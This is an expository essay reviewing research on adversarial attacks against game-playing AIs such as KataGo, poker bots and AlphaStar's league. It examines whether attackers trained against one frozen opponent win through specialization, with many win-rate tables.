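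"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a loop of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In the proof, each player uses its opening moves, on its own half of the board, to encode its identity. Both players then consult a table that lists who should win, and the other player loses on purpose. The table can produce any pattern of results, including a loop. But nobody who wanted to win would play this way, so the proof has little bearing on strong players.

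The evidence that the top narrows comes from experiments. For games including Connect Four and Go on a 3-by-3 board, Czarnecki and colleagues generated about a thousand programs per game, using standard search methods with different depths and random seeds. Some of the programs tried to lose. The researchers found the mixture of programs that no other program could beat on average, known as a Nash equilibrium, and called the programs in it the top cluster. They removed that cluster and repeated the process with the rest. A large cluster means a lot of looping at that level of skill, and the largest clusters were in the middle.

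Wang and colleagues present their attack as a challenge to the claim that Go is nearly transitive at high levels. If the claim were true, results involving an engine as strong as KataGo should be nearly transitive, so a program that beats KataGo 97% of the time should not lose to a novice.

The attack is most damaging to a simplified version of the claim, which Czarnecki and colleagues use for some of their theory. This version sorts players into layers, and everyone in a higher layer beats everyone in a lower one. Any loop must then fit inside a single layer, so KataGo and a novice would have to share one. Czarnecki and colleagues don't think real games are this tidy. When they group players into clusters, they require only that a higher cluster does at least as well as a lower one overall.

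However, defining skill by cluster makes the attacker, a program with a beginner's rank, as skilled as KataGo. In a pool of KataGo, a top professional, a novice and the attacker, the novice isn't in the top cluster, because the professional does better against everyone. But KataGo beats the professional, the professional would presumably beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo, so all three belong to the top cluster. The Go result is therefore consistent with the ordering of the clusters, but it shows that the top one can contain much more looping than a sample of ordinary programs would suggest.

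The claim holds up better for human play. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, used records of more than a billion games from two online servers and found the same shape, with less looping at high ratings than in the middle. Looping peaked at ratings between about 1,300 and 1,700, where most players are, so the amount of data at each level may explain some of the pattern. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar shape for human games of xiangqi, or Chinese chess. But both studies group players by rating, so one specialist's strange results would disappear into the group's average. Also, few people could play a million practice games against one opponent who never changes.

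A single rating can also be defended on purely logical grounds. A player who never makes a mistake can't lose a match in which both sides take each colour equally often, so loops must disappear at the very top, and KataGo is probably just too far from perfect play. But this makes the defence much less useful, because an engine can evidently be far better than any human and still be vulnerable to loops, and nobody knows how much better it would have to be to avoid them.

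The claim seems defensible for players who learned against many different opponents, but not for players who trained to beat just one. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves warned that a learning algorithm whose only goal is to beat certain opponents may find a very weak strategy that does so, and they pointed to exploits against programs for the computer games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that the choice of opponent shouldn't matter in a purely transitive game, because whoever does best against one opponent also does best against all the others. If Go were purely transitive, training against KataGo alone would have produced a strong Go player.

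### Evenly matched, but not equally easy to beat

The card-game agents from the previous section show another limit of ratings. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic*, Rubin (2026) tested them in September 2026 in a game where players can't see each other's hands. ByteRL, which won the game's 2022 competition, chooses its moves directly from a neural network. Rubin built an agent that also searches. It samples possible hands for the opponent, tests plans for its whole turn against them, and picks the plan with the best average result.

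The search agent won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL, so Elo would rate them almost equally. Rubin then froze each agent and trained a separate attacker against it for 250 rounds. After training, the attackers won 90.1% of games against ByteRL and 61.9% against the search agent, equivalent to Elo leads of about 380 and 80 points.

Rubin trained only one attacker per agent, and another run might have found a better attack on either agent. The agents were also less evenly matched than the 50.5% suggests. That figure comes from a version of the search agent that sampled 64 possibilities without knowing the cards in the opponent's deck, while the version under attack sampled 16 and knew the cards. With that knowledge, the search agent won 59.6% of its games against ByteRL in another test, so the version under attack was probably the better player. But that lead is only about 70 Elo points,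 much less than the 300-point difference between the attackers' results.

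## The specialist as a best response to one opponent

Rubin trained each attacker against one frozen agent, as Wang and colleagues did in Go. The ideal result of such training is what game theory calls a best response, a strategy that scores as high as possible against one fixed opponent. A strategy here is a complete plan that gives the probability of every move in every situation a player can face. If u(a, v) is the attacker's average score when it plays strategy a and the victim plays strategy v, a best response to v is any a that maximizes u(a, v).

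Exploitability measures how much a best response gains. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, perfect play guarantees each side a certain average score, the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, give the standard definition, which from the attacker's side reads

exploitability of v = (highest u(a, v) that any a achieves) − (value of the game to the attacker)

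In these terms, a Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that both have an exploitability of zero.

If a win in Go counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the value of the game is 0 when the players take each colour equally often. The cyclic attacker won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, an average score of about 0.95, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.95 out of a possible 1. The attacker loses to novices, yet its score against KataGo is within about 0.05 of what a perfect best response would get. Nobody can calculate KataGo's exact exploitability, because Go has around 10^170 possible decision points, so researchers train or program an attacker and treat its score as a lower limit.

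### Why a frozen victim is easier to learn against

When two players learn at the same time, a move that works today may fail tomorrow because the opponent has adapted, and the two can cycle through strategies without improving. Freezing the victim removes this difficulty. Its replies become part of the environment, so each of the attacker's moves leads to the possible next positions with fixed probabilities. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) relies on this fact. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour with the highest average reward in a fixed environment, and against a frozen victim that behaviour is a best response.

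The attacker also doesn't need to be unpredictable. If it chooses at random between two strategies, its average score is the weighted average of their scores, so no mixture can do better than the best strategy in it. At least one best response to a frozen victim therefore does the same thing every time in the same situation. An opponent that can adapt may beat such a player very easily.

### What exploiting an opponent costs

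Suppose an opponent plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%, and each round is worth 1 to the winner and −1 to the loser. Always playing paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%, for an average of 0.1. Rock averages 0 and scissors −0.1, so paper is the only best response, and the opponent's exploitability is 0.1. But always playing paper loses every round to a player who always plays scissors, so its exploitability is 1, ten times the opponent's.

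Balanced play, which chooses each move a third of the time, averages 0 against every opponent. A cautious player could choose paper with probability p and play balanced otherwise. This gains an average of 0.1p a round against the original opponent but risks losing an average of p a round to a different one, so the ratio of gain to risk is one to ten whatever p is.

A better compromise is to play paper two-thirds of the time and rock one-third. This earns an average of 0.067 points a round against this opponent and loses at most a third of a point a round on average against any opponent. With p at one-third, the simpler mixture has the same worst case but earns half as much against this opponent, because it still plays scissors, which loses on average.

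| Strategy | Average against the 40/30/30 opponent | Average against the worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced, with extra paper (p = 1/3) | 0.033 | −0.333 |
| Two-thirds paper, one-third rock | 0.067 | −0.333 |
| Always paper | 0.100 | −1 |

The last third of the possible profit therefore accounts for two-thirds of the risk.

### Poker specialists against other opponents

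Johanson and colleagues measured this trade-off in two-player limit Texas Hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They built a specialist against each of seven existing programs. They typically recorded each victim playing 5 million hands against an opponent that called and raised at random, and counted how often the victim chose each action in each kind of situation. From these counts they built a model of the victim in a simplified game that grouped similar hands together, then computed a best response to that model. They then played every specialist against all seven programs and against CFR5, a program that approximates a Nash equilibrium.

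Winnings are in thousandths of a small bet per hand, and a player who folds every hand loses 750. The two weakest victims, A60 and A80, were failed attempts to build exploitative programs. The others were serious competitors.

| Victim | Specialist's winnings from its victim | Specialist's average against the other seven | Safer version's winnings from the victim | Safer version's average against the other seven |
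|---|---|---|---|---|
| A60 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −63 | 234 | 32 |
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 |
| S1399 | 118 | −30 | 112 | 50 |
| S1239 | 106 | −11 | 111 | 52 |
| S2298 | 33 | −2 | 31 | 57 |

Every specialist beat its own victim, but the specialists lost 42 of their 49 other pairings, including all seven against CFR5. A60 is a bad player that loses to CFR5 by 93, yet it beat all six specialists fitted to other opponents.

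Most of the seven exceptions involve closely related victims. S1239 and S1399 came from the same method and the same simplified game, and differ only in how long the computation ran. The specialist against S1399 also beat S1239, but despite the victims' similarity it won only 75, almost a third less than the 106 that S1239's own specialist won.

The safer versions come from a method called the restricted Nash response, which solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and is otherwise free to play as well as possible. A p near 1 gives something close to a best response, and a p near 0 gives something close to equilibrium play. Johanson and colleagues, who named the method, prove that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability wins more against the model. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the method gives balanced play until p reaches 5/6,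 two-thirds paper and one-third rock from there to 20/21, and paper every time above that.

In the experiment, p was set so that each strategy's own exploitability would be about 100 in the simplified game. The strategy fitted to A60 gave up nearly three-quarters of its winnings from A60, but it no longer lost heavily to any opponent. It averaged 78 over all eight opponents, compared with 56 for CFR5, but that lead came entirely from playing A60. When each strategy's result against the opponent it was fitted to is left out, CFR5 is ahead of all seven fitted strategies, though the three fitted to the S programs trail it by only 2 to 4.

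Johanson and colleagues also tested a program against opponents that nobody had modelled. The program had four of the safer strategies and chose among them according to its results during a match. It won more than CFR5 did against two independently developed competition programs, while a program with the four pure specialists did badly against them. Some of what the safer strategies had learned therefore helped against unfamiliar opponents.

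### A simple attack on strong poker bots

In no-limit poker, where players may bet any amount they have, the game is far too large for an exact best response. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, used a crude substitute that they call local best response. It needs no training, but it does need access to the victim's strategy. There are 1,326 possible two-card hands, and after each of the victim's actions the method updates the probability of every hand, using how often the victim would take that action with it. It then looks one action ahead and assumes that neither player will bet again. If w is the chance of winning at the end, calling is worth

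w × (chips in the pot) − (1 − w) × (chips needed to call)

For a bet, the method also includes the chance that the victim folds. It picks the action with the highest value, or folds if no action has a value above zero.

Lisý and Bowling tested four bots from the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including the second- and third-placed entries from 2016. With the best settings they found, the method won between 3,302 and 5,062 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The bots would have lost only 750 by folding every hand. In the competition itself, the top three had finished within 17 of one another, so nobody could have inferred such large losses from their results against each other. The third-placed bot, Act1, lost the least to the attack, although it had lost head-to-head to the second-placed bot, Slumbot.

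Most of the weakness came from the way the bots group similar hands and treat them alike. The attack uses the exact cards, so it can find situations where the grouping leads to a mistake.

The attack is not a good poker player in general. Lisý and Bowling ran it against a bot that doesn't group hands but considers only a few bet sizes. When the attack was limited to the same sizes, it lost 536 a hand, although a true best response would have won 90. When it could use other sizes, it won 2,403. The same simple procedure can lose or win heavily, depending on whether it can reach the situations that the victim handles badly.

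Its settings mattered as much as the victim's quality. Against Slumbot, it won 522 when it could only fold or call, and 763 when it chose among 56 bet sizes from the start. When it called through the first two rounds and then chose among four actions, it won 4,020. Testing only the first two versions would have made Slumbot look several times more robust than it is.

### Learned best responses to AlphaZero

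Timbers and colleagues replaced the poker-specific rules with a neural network that learns from games against the victim, combined with a search that uses the victim's own strategy to predict its replies. In small games where the exact best response is known, their method usually earned at least 95% as much as that response. Against a reconstruction of Slumbot, it won 1,259, which is more than Lisý and Bowling's simpler method won when it could bet from the first round. But the simpler method won more than three times as much when it waited to bet, so a more sophisticated attack can easily miss weaknesses that a simpler one finds.

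Timbers and colleagues also attacked two Go programs trained by the AlphaZero method, which differed in how they learned to evaluate positions. Both programs searched 800 positions per move. The weaker program won only 23% of its games against the stronger one, a gap of about 207 Elo points, but it was harder to exploit. The learned attacker won about 20% of its games against the weaker program and 40% against the stronger. Both figures greatly understated how exploitable the programs were. Training the attacker with a curriculum of increasing search raised its win rate to around 90%. Comparing two programs by the results of an attack that only partly succeeds is therefore risky, since a better attack might reverse the order.

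Timbers and colleagues report no games between these attackers and any other opponent. Their results show that AlphaZero-style programs can lose to learned best responses, but not whether the attackers were good or bad at Go.

Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. In Leduc poker, a game with a six-card deck, Timbers and colleagues compared a player who always folds with one who roughly approximates equilibrium play. Their exploitabilities are nearly identical (1 and 1.01), but the attacker took longer to learn to beat the approximate equilibrium player. It's obvious how to beat a player who always folds, while the other player's mistakes are scattered over many situations.

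### Exploiters in AlphaStar's league and after

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, used specialists as training partners. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained a league of agents of different types. The main agents, which were to become the finished players, trained against one another and against earlier members of the league. Main exploiters played only against the current main agents and looked for their weaknesses. League exploiters played against all past members to find flaws the whole league shared. The training procedure periodically reset both types of exploiter, which encouraged variety. Vinyals and colleagues warn that the specialist strategies are "not necessarily robust against exploitation".

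Training against the exploiters made the main agents better. In a smaller version of the experiment, with one map and one type of army, main agents trained without exploiters reached a test Elo of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824.

The exploiters' own strength is less clear. In a tournament among all the league's players, the main exploiters did worse as training went on, which Vinyals and colleagues attribute to increasingly robust main agents. The tournament didn't include human players, so it didn't test whether an exploiter would lose to a novice. That seems unlikely. Unlike the Go attackers, every agent in the league began as a copy of a network trained to imitate human games, which by itself ranked above 84% of human players. Training also penalized every agent for moving away from that network, so an exploiter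 could specialize and still keep much of this ordinary skill.

An agent trained in a league can still be exploited. Ding (2026), in the dissertation *Reinforcement Learning*, reports tests on agents trained to play fighting games such as Street Fighter. The agents were trained by five methods, including a league like AlphaStar's, and each then stayed fixed while a new exploiter trained against it. The exploiters won 94% of their matches against the league-trained agents and between 88% and 100% against the rest. On the left side of the screen, the league-trained agent had an Elo rating 600 points above that of an agent that had learned alongside its opponent, yet exploiters beat the two agents in 94% and 96% of matches, respectively. People also beat the trained agents fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and kicking low at the right moment.

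These agents were not especially strong, however. The game's built-in opponent had a higher rating than nine of the ten agents (five methods, with one agent for each side of the screen). Ding's results are good evidence that training against a varied population doesn't remove exploitable flaws at this level of play, but weaker evidence about agents as good as AlphaStar.

Results were more encouraging in Liar's Poker, a smaller game of bidding and bluffing. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested an agent called Solly by training new best-response agents against saved versions of it. They easily beat a version that had trained for 10,000 steps, but later versions were increasingly hard to beat. This is expected, since Solly's self-play method aims for an equilibrium. But as with Slumbot, an attacker may fail only because it missed a weakness.

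### Exploiting weak play without becoming a specialist

The poker results suggest keeping a sound basic strategy and departing from it only when an opponent shows a weakness. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained an agent to do this. Its network receives a record of every hand the agent has played against the current opponent. During training, the agent faced strong versions of itself, older versions, and deliberately flawed players, such as one that raises nearly every time and one that almost always folds.

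In Leduc poker, the agent won 1.10 big blinds per hand from the flawed players it had trained against and 1.16 from twelve new ones. When the record of earlier hands was hidden, the same network won 0.54 and 0.52. About half of its winnings therefore came from adapting to its opponent, and this skill carried over to the new players. The agent also came close to breaking even against an equilibrium player.

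That last result is weaker evidence of soundness than it may seem. Always playing paper also breaks even against balanced play in rock-paper-scissors. An equilibrium player in poker does profit from some kinds of mistake, so the result is some evidence, but such a player doesn't target the agent's particular flaws. A better test would be to freeze the agent and train an attacker against it. The flawed opponents also kept to fixed styles, with one exception in an even simpler game, and none tried to mislead the agent about how they would play later.

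### Must a specialist be a weak player?

A best response to a victim is any strategy that achieves the highest possible score against it. Several strategies may do so, and they need not be weak against other opponents. A perfect Go player would presumably win nearly every game against KataGo, so it would be about as good a response to KataGo as the cyclic attacker, while also being a far better player in general.

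In some games, though, a best response has to be exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, paper is the only best response to the 40/30/30 opponent, and any safer strategy earns less. Poker is similar because the amount won matters as well as who wins, and a player has to depart from equilibrium play to win as much as possible from a bad opponent. CFR5 beat A60 by 93, while A60's specialist won 2,170, and better equilibrium play would not have closed that gap.

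An attacker has less need to specialize in Go than in a game with hidden cards. A win by half a point counts as much as a win by a hundred, and neither player has hidden information to protect by being unpredictable. An attacker could in principle beat KataGo with moves that are good against everyone, so the attacker's weakness against other opponents must come from how it learned.

A specialist can play badly against other opponents partly because it lacks experience. In positions that the victim never allows, a best response can make any move without affecting its score, and a learner that has only played the victim has never seen those positions. A novice whose moves differ from KataGo's soon reaches them. An attacker may also adopt moves that work only because the victim will later make a mistake, as the cyclic attacker does when it gives away most of the board. If those moves win nearly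 every game, the attacker gains little in further training by switching to sounder play.

Both causes depend on where the learner starts and whom it meets. AlphaStar's exploiters started with human skills, while the Go attackers started from random network weights. The safer poker strategies had to allow for an opponent who didn't fit the model, but some of them still won almost as much from the opponent they were built to beat. The one fitted to S1239 won 111 from it, slightly more than the full specialist, which was only an approximate best response. It also beat every other program except CFR5, which beat it by 20.

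How well a specialist does against other opponents also depends on how strong its victim is. In the poker experiment, the specialists against A60 and A80 did worst against everyone else, while those against the three S programs nearly broke even. A strong victim makes fewer mistakes and punishes bad play, so a player has to be fairly good to profit from it at all. The cyclic attacker is an exception, because it beats an engine as strong as KataGo without being an excellent Go player. The difference is probably that a poker player's profit adds up over thousands of hands, whereas a single large capture can decide a game of Go. KataGo can punish nearly everything the attacker does and still lose, as long as the attacker reliably gets it to allow that capture.

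## Tests of whether specialization wins the Go games

The experiments by Wang and colleagues support an argument with four premises:

1. The attacker is weak against players it did not train on.
2. Making it stronger in a general way, by letting it search more, does not help it.
3. Giving it better knowledge of the victim does help it.
4. Changing the victim hurts it.

The conclusion is that the attacker wins because it is adapted to its victim. A specialist should show all four signs, but the strength of the argument depends on the evidence that a generally weaker attacker wouldn't show them too.

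The first premise is the least useful for distinguishing the two explanations, because both predict that a novice can beat the attacker. It only rules out that the attacker is better at Go than KataGo. The attacker lacked a good model of its human opponents, but having one would hardly raise it from about 17 kyu to superhuman strength.

### More search adds little

Letting a Go engine search more is the easiest way to strengthen it without retraining. But the cyclic attacker doesn't improve when it searches beyond 600 visits a move, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that its strategy doesn't benefit from looking further ahead.

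This test leaves the attacker almost no room to improve. It already wins about 96% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Doubling search usually adds about 150 Elo points, which would raise the attacker's win rate only to about 98%. Each setting had about 150 games, too few to detect such a change reliably.

The pass attacker won only 15% of its games against KataGo at 8 visits, which left plenty of room for improvement, but giving it more visits did not raise its win rate. However, both attackers' usual search treats KataGo as if it chose moves without searching, so a longer search finds better answers to replies that the real KataGo may never make. More search could therefore fail to help even if a better Go player using the same trick would win more often.

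Varying the size of the attacker's network would test the effect of general strength more cleanly, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Tseng and colleagues did this systematically. All their successful attackers use the same small network design.

Tseng and colleagues also started one attacker from a copy of KataGo's own network, so it began with all of its victim's skill, and trained it against KataGo in the usual way. Its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point their other attackers had clearly begun to improve. This suggests that being good at Go doesn't help much in finding the exploit, and may get in the way. But this was a single run that might have improved later, and it doesn't show how well a strong player would do if it already knew the exploit.

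### Better predictions of the victim help a lot

The evidence for the third premise comes from changing how the attacker predicts KataGo's replies. Against KataGo at 8 visits, switching to the exact model of KataGo's search raised the pass attacker's win rate from 15% to 88%, an improvement of about 640 Elo points with no further training. The extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, since using more computation for extra visits with the model that needs less of it brought no improvement.

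An older version of the cyclic attacker, trained only against victims with up to 256 visits, shows the same pattern. It lost some games to KataGo with search when it used the low-compute model and won every game when it used the exact one. The final version did so well with the low-compute model that switching to the exact one made no difference at up to 128 victim visits, the most that Wang and colleagues had the compute to test.

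Against much deeper search, even a rough model of KataGo's thinking seems to help. The final attacker lost 9 of its 50 games against KataGo at a million visits. Pelrine found that in five of the nine it had reached a winning position and then let the trapped stones escape. The team took the last winning position from each of these games and had the attacker choose again, this time simulating some of KataGo's search:

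| Visits simulated for KataGo | Mistakes corrected, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 (the usual model) | 0 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 5 |

Simulating 100 visits, a ten-thousandth of what KataGo was really doing, was enough to fix three of the five.

Knowing exactly how KataGo will reply would help any player win more games, even a generally weaker one. The comparison therefore shows that information about the victim is valuable during a game, but not that the attacker's network had to be fitted to the victim beforehand. Testing that would require giving an ordinary weak network an exact model of KataGo and seeing whether it still lost.

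Good predictions of KataGo's moves are also neither sufficient nor necessary for winning. They were no longer enough for the pass attacker once KataGo searched 16 positions a move. The final cyclic attacker wins most games against KataGo at ten million visits, even though it predicts KataGo's replies as if KataGo didn't search at all. Whatever information the attacker uses about a searching KataGo must therefore come mostly from its own network, which acquired it through training. Its success with such a poor model of KataGo is evidence that training fitted it to KataGo.

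The pass attacker's accurate predictions also suggest that it wasn't winning by accident. On its second-to-last move, its typical error in predicting the final score was under 2 points, while KataGo's was over 220. It predicted that it would win 98.6% of the games, and it won 98.8%.

### Changing the victim usually hurts

Early in its training, the pass attacker won more than 90% of its games against both the current KataGo network and one from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training. As it continued training against the current network, its win rate against the older one fell to around 22%. Wang and colleagues also trained a separate attacker against each network and tested both attackers on both networks. Each attacker did better against the network it had trained on, at every level of search. If the attackers had been winning through general skill, both should have done better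 against the older network, which is the weaker player.

The cyclic attacker does worse against a very early KataGo network, as small as its own, than against the superhuman one. Its win rate against the early network began to fall just as it was learning to beat the later ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early network also fails to detect the trap. When it is far ahead, the early network plays many unnecessary defensive moves, as human beginners do, and some of them happen to save the group. However, the attacker did well against the network from a quarter of the way through training, so changing the victim doesn't always lower its win rate.

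Engines from other projects are a harder test for the cyclic attacker, which won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, an open-source engine, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Leela Zero searched 40,000 positions a move and ELF OpenGo searched 80,000, but deep search can't explain the low win rates, because the attacker wins 82% of its games against KataGo at a million visits. Its wins against the two engines came from capturing a loop. *Transfer*, the project's page on these matches, lists two wins over Leela Zero by 354.5 and 367.5 points, the largest margins the board allows.

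These results are limited as evidence for specialization in two ways. First, the attacker still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, so some of the drop may come from bad predictions during the game rather than from a badly fitted network. Second, 6.1% is low only compared with 97%. Even the best human players almost never beat these engines, so a novice-level program that wins one game in sixteen has found a weakness the engines share.

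An experienced Go player, commenting on the post by Gleave and colleagues, suggests that other engines have much the same flaw, but that the attacker has memorized particular sequences for setting up the loop against KataGo. This explanation fits both facts, and it would make the attacker a specialist in the set-up more than in the flaw.

### The missing control

The obvious control would be to have an ordinary self-play network of the attacker's size play KataGo, using the attacker's kind of search. The three early KataGo networks that the cyclic attacker played first would be suitable, but Wang and colleagues report no matches between them and the version of KataGo they attacked. If one of these networks won a fair share of its games, most of the case for specialization would fail. That would be very surprising, but ordinary ratings have already predicted results poorly here.

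The nearest substitute is the cyclic attacker's own history, because its network and search stayed the same while its training continued. After about 220 million steps, it was consistently beating KataGo without search. It lured KataGo into building a large group with few empty points beside it, surrounded that group with stones KataGo could capture, and took the whole group when KataGo failed to detect the danger. This version won almost no games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. By about 270 million steps, the attacker had mostly switched to loops, but it still struggled against search until nearly 500 million, when it began to set traps that KataGo had to search further ahead to avoid.

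So a small, odd player that had already trained against KataGo for a long time could not beat KataGo with search. It needed a more specific exploit. The attacker may also have become better at Go in general, and Wang and colleagues rated only the finished version. But that version ranks at about 17 kyu, so its general play can't have improved enough to explain the jump from almost no wins to 96%.

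Human players provide another rough control. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and nearly all of them were weaker than it. As far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited either flaw before. If general weakness were enough to beat KataGo, some of these players should have been winning regularly. But people tend to play sensible moves, so this is weaker evidence about players who are weak and also play strangely.

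### Random moves can be enough

To see whether strange play could win without any learning, Wang and colleagues wrote four simple programs:

- One plays random legal moves anywhere on the board.
- One plays random moves as near the edge as it can.
- One fills the board from the edge in a spiral.
- One copies the opponent's last move, reflected across a diagonal, which is an old trick among human players.

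Without search, the quarter-trained KataGo network lost every game to both the random-move program and the edge program. Neither program depends on detailed knowledge of that network, so these results are the clearest evidence that an attacker doesn't always have to specialize.

The flaw is almost certainly premature passing. Once the team added the patch against passing, the same network lost only to the copying program. All four programs also had a rule to pass if the victim passed and passing would win the game. This rule is a small help, and the trained attacker's behaviour had inspired the programs, but anyone who knows the scoring rules would also pass then.

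When KataGo did not search, the edge program won 45% of its games as White against the version that the trained attackers faced, but it almost never won as Black. Its wins usually came from the few extra points White gets for moving second, whereas the trained pass attacker won with both colours, often by more than 50 points. None of the four programs did well once KataGo searched even 4 positions a move, or against the patched version.

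Specialization therefore matters more as the victim gets better. Playing random stones is enough to beat an immature network with no search, and a crude strategy wins almost half its games as White against a mature one. Nobody has shown an untrained or generally weak player beating KataGo at a superhuman setting, and the loop seems too elaborate to arise by chance.

### Skill still matters

The attacker's missed captures show that carrying out the exploit takes skill. Against KataGo at a million visits, the attacker won 41 of 50 games. It lost five games in which it let a trapped group escape, and winning those would have raised its total to 46. These failures were partly due to bad predictions of KataGo's defence, but Wang and colleagues also suspect that the attacker plays weakly in general and may itself misjudge groups that form loops.

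This complicates the second premise. More search with a poor model doesn't help, but a player who could count liberties (the empty points next to a group) more reliably, or hold more of the rest of the board, would presumably convert more of its traps into wins. Specialization explains how a novice-level program can win at all, but its lack of ordinary skill probably explains some of the 18% of games it loses.

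### Breaking the fit and restoring it

Training the victim against one flaw, while keeping its general strength roughly the same, tests specialization more directly than using a different victim. KataGo's developer did this in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. The last network before the change lost all 50 test games to the attacker at 200 visits. A network from five months later lost 5.9% of its games without search and none of 400 with search.

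Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker against the hardened networks for another 1,155 V100-days. It then won 47% of its games against the later network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing loops, but it now built them along the side of the board instead of in the corner. Its win rate against the KataGo it had originally trained on fell from 97% to 56%. The attacker improved against its new training opponents but got worse against its old one, which should not have happened if it was simply getting better at Go. This is probably the best single piece of evidence for specialization.

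Tseng and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They attacked two later KataGo networks, from December 2023 and May 2024, which had received three to five times as much of this defensive training. They also hardened the 2022 network over nine rounds. In each round, they trained the engine to beat the latest attacker, with 18% of its games against that attacker and the rest against itself, and then trained the attacker against the improved engine. The final engine was about 107 Elo points weaker than the original at ordinary Go, but still clearly superhuman. As a third defence, they trained the transformer engine to test whether KataGo's type of network caused the vulnerability.

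New attackers beat all of these engines:

| Victim | Attacker's share of victim's training compute | Win rate | Win rate when victim searches more | Flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 6% | 91% at 512 visits | Drops sharply above 1,024 | Gift |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 13% | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | Loop |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | Loop |
| Nine-round engine | 26% | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | Loop |
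| Nine-round engine | 5% | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | Loop |
| Nine-round engine | 9% | 91% at 512 | 5% at 4,096 | Loop |
| Transformer engine | 467% | 78% at 65,536 | Not tested | Loop |

The attacks that used the least compute are also the most fragile. The one that used 5% of its victim's compute works at a superhuman setting but almost stops working when the victim searches eight times as much. Leaving aside the briefly trained transformer engine, the attacks that still work against deep search used 9% to 26% of their victims' compute.

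The "gift" attack is the only one that doesn't involve a loop. KataGo lets the attacker capture two stones for no good reason, and then needs to capture one back. That move would repeat an earlier whole-board position, which the rules forbid, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo's network had trained under this rule and even receives the forbidden moves as part of its input.

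One of the loop attacks is so specific that it stops working as Black when a single KataGo setting is turned off. The attacker passes on its first few turns. As Black, this should lose at once, because KataGo could pass too and win on White's extra points, but the setting stops it from doing so. Tseng and colleagues expect, however, that training the attacker with the setting off would have produced another loop attack.

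### Fitted to a victim or to a flaw

The new attackers differ a great deal in how well they do against engines they didn't train on. These are some of the results that Tseng and colleagues report:

| Attacker trained against | Tested against | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 (gift) | KataGo, 2022, at 4 visits | 0% |
| KataGo, December 2023 (loop) | KataGo, May 2024, at 4,096 | 3% |
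| KataGo, May 2024 | KataGo, December 2023, at 65,536 | 35% |
| Nine-round engine (26% of compute) | KataGo, December 2023, at 4,096 | 36% |
| Nine-round engine (5% of compute) | KataGo, December 2023, at 256 | 4% |

The gift attacker looks like a specialist against one engine because it could produce the gift positions against only that opponent. KataGo's developer examined older networks and found that they misjudged these positions too, so the flaw was already there. This fits the explanation for the poor results against Leela Zero.

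Other attackers are fitted to a kind of flaw rather than closely to one network, and that is often enough to win. The attacker trained against the May 2024 KataGo did better against the December 2023 version at 65,536 visits than the loop attacker trained for that version, which won 27%. The final attacker from the nine rounds could beat every earlier version of its victim. The attacker trained against the transformer engine was also highly effective against a network of KataGo's type that it had never played, which Tseng and colleagues had trained for comparison.

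The December 2023 loop attacker had a low win rate against the later KataGo because KataGo's developer had added positions from that attacker, and from the gift attacker, to the training games in February 2024. Each defence worked well against attacks the engine had already seen and poorly against new variations. To a person, the new loops look almost the same as the old ones, and the same simple defence works against both, which is to capture the stones inside the loop before the loop itself is lost.

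### Why the same flaw keeps coming back

David Wu suspects that KataGo's network evaluates a group by passing information from each stone to its neighbours. If the group forms a loop, the information can return to where it started, so the network may count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. If he is right, the flaw results from KataGo's convolutional design, in which each layer combines information from nearby points.

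The transformer engine was a test of this idea, since a transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. The engine won two of three games against professionals, according to *Vision transformer*, the project's page about it. Yet it lost 2.5% of its games at 512 visits to the original cyclic attacker, which had never played it, and most of its games to the retrained one. In the losses shown on the page, the original attacker lost by at least 261.5 points, so its wins did not come from good play.

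Tseng and colleagues also built a small position, on an 11-by-11 board, in which Black is winning and one group forms a loop. At 512 visits, the transformer engine gave White an 80% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the loop, its estimate for White fell to 1.7%, which is about right. No attacker was involved, so the flaw is in the engine itself. At 2,048 visits the engine evaluated the original position correctly, but in a real game an attacker can learn to make the danger harder to find.

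Convolution is therefore not the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because an engine that plays only against itself may never have to learn how loops of stones get captured. They also found that both the transformer engine and the comparison network became more vulnerable to the original attacker as training made them stronger. Much larger transformers or other training methods, such as a league of varied opponents, might do better, but they tested neither.

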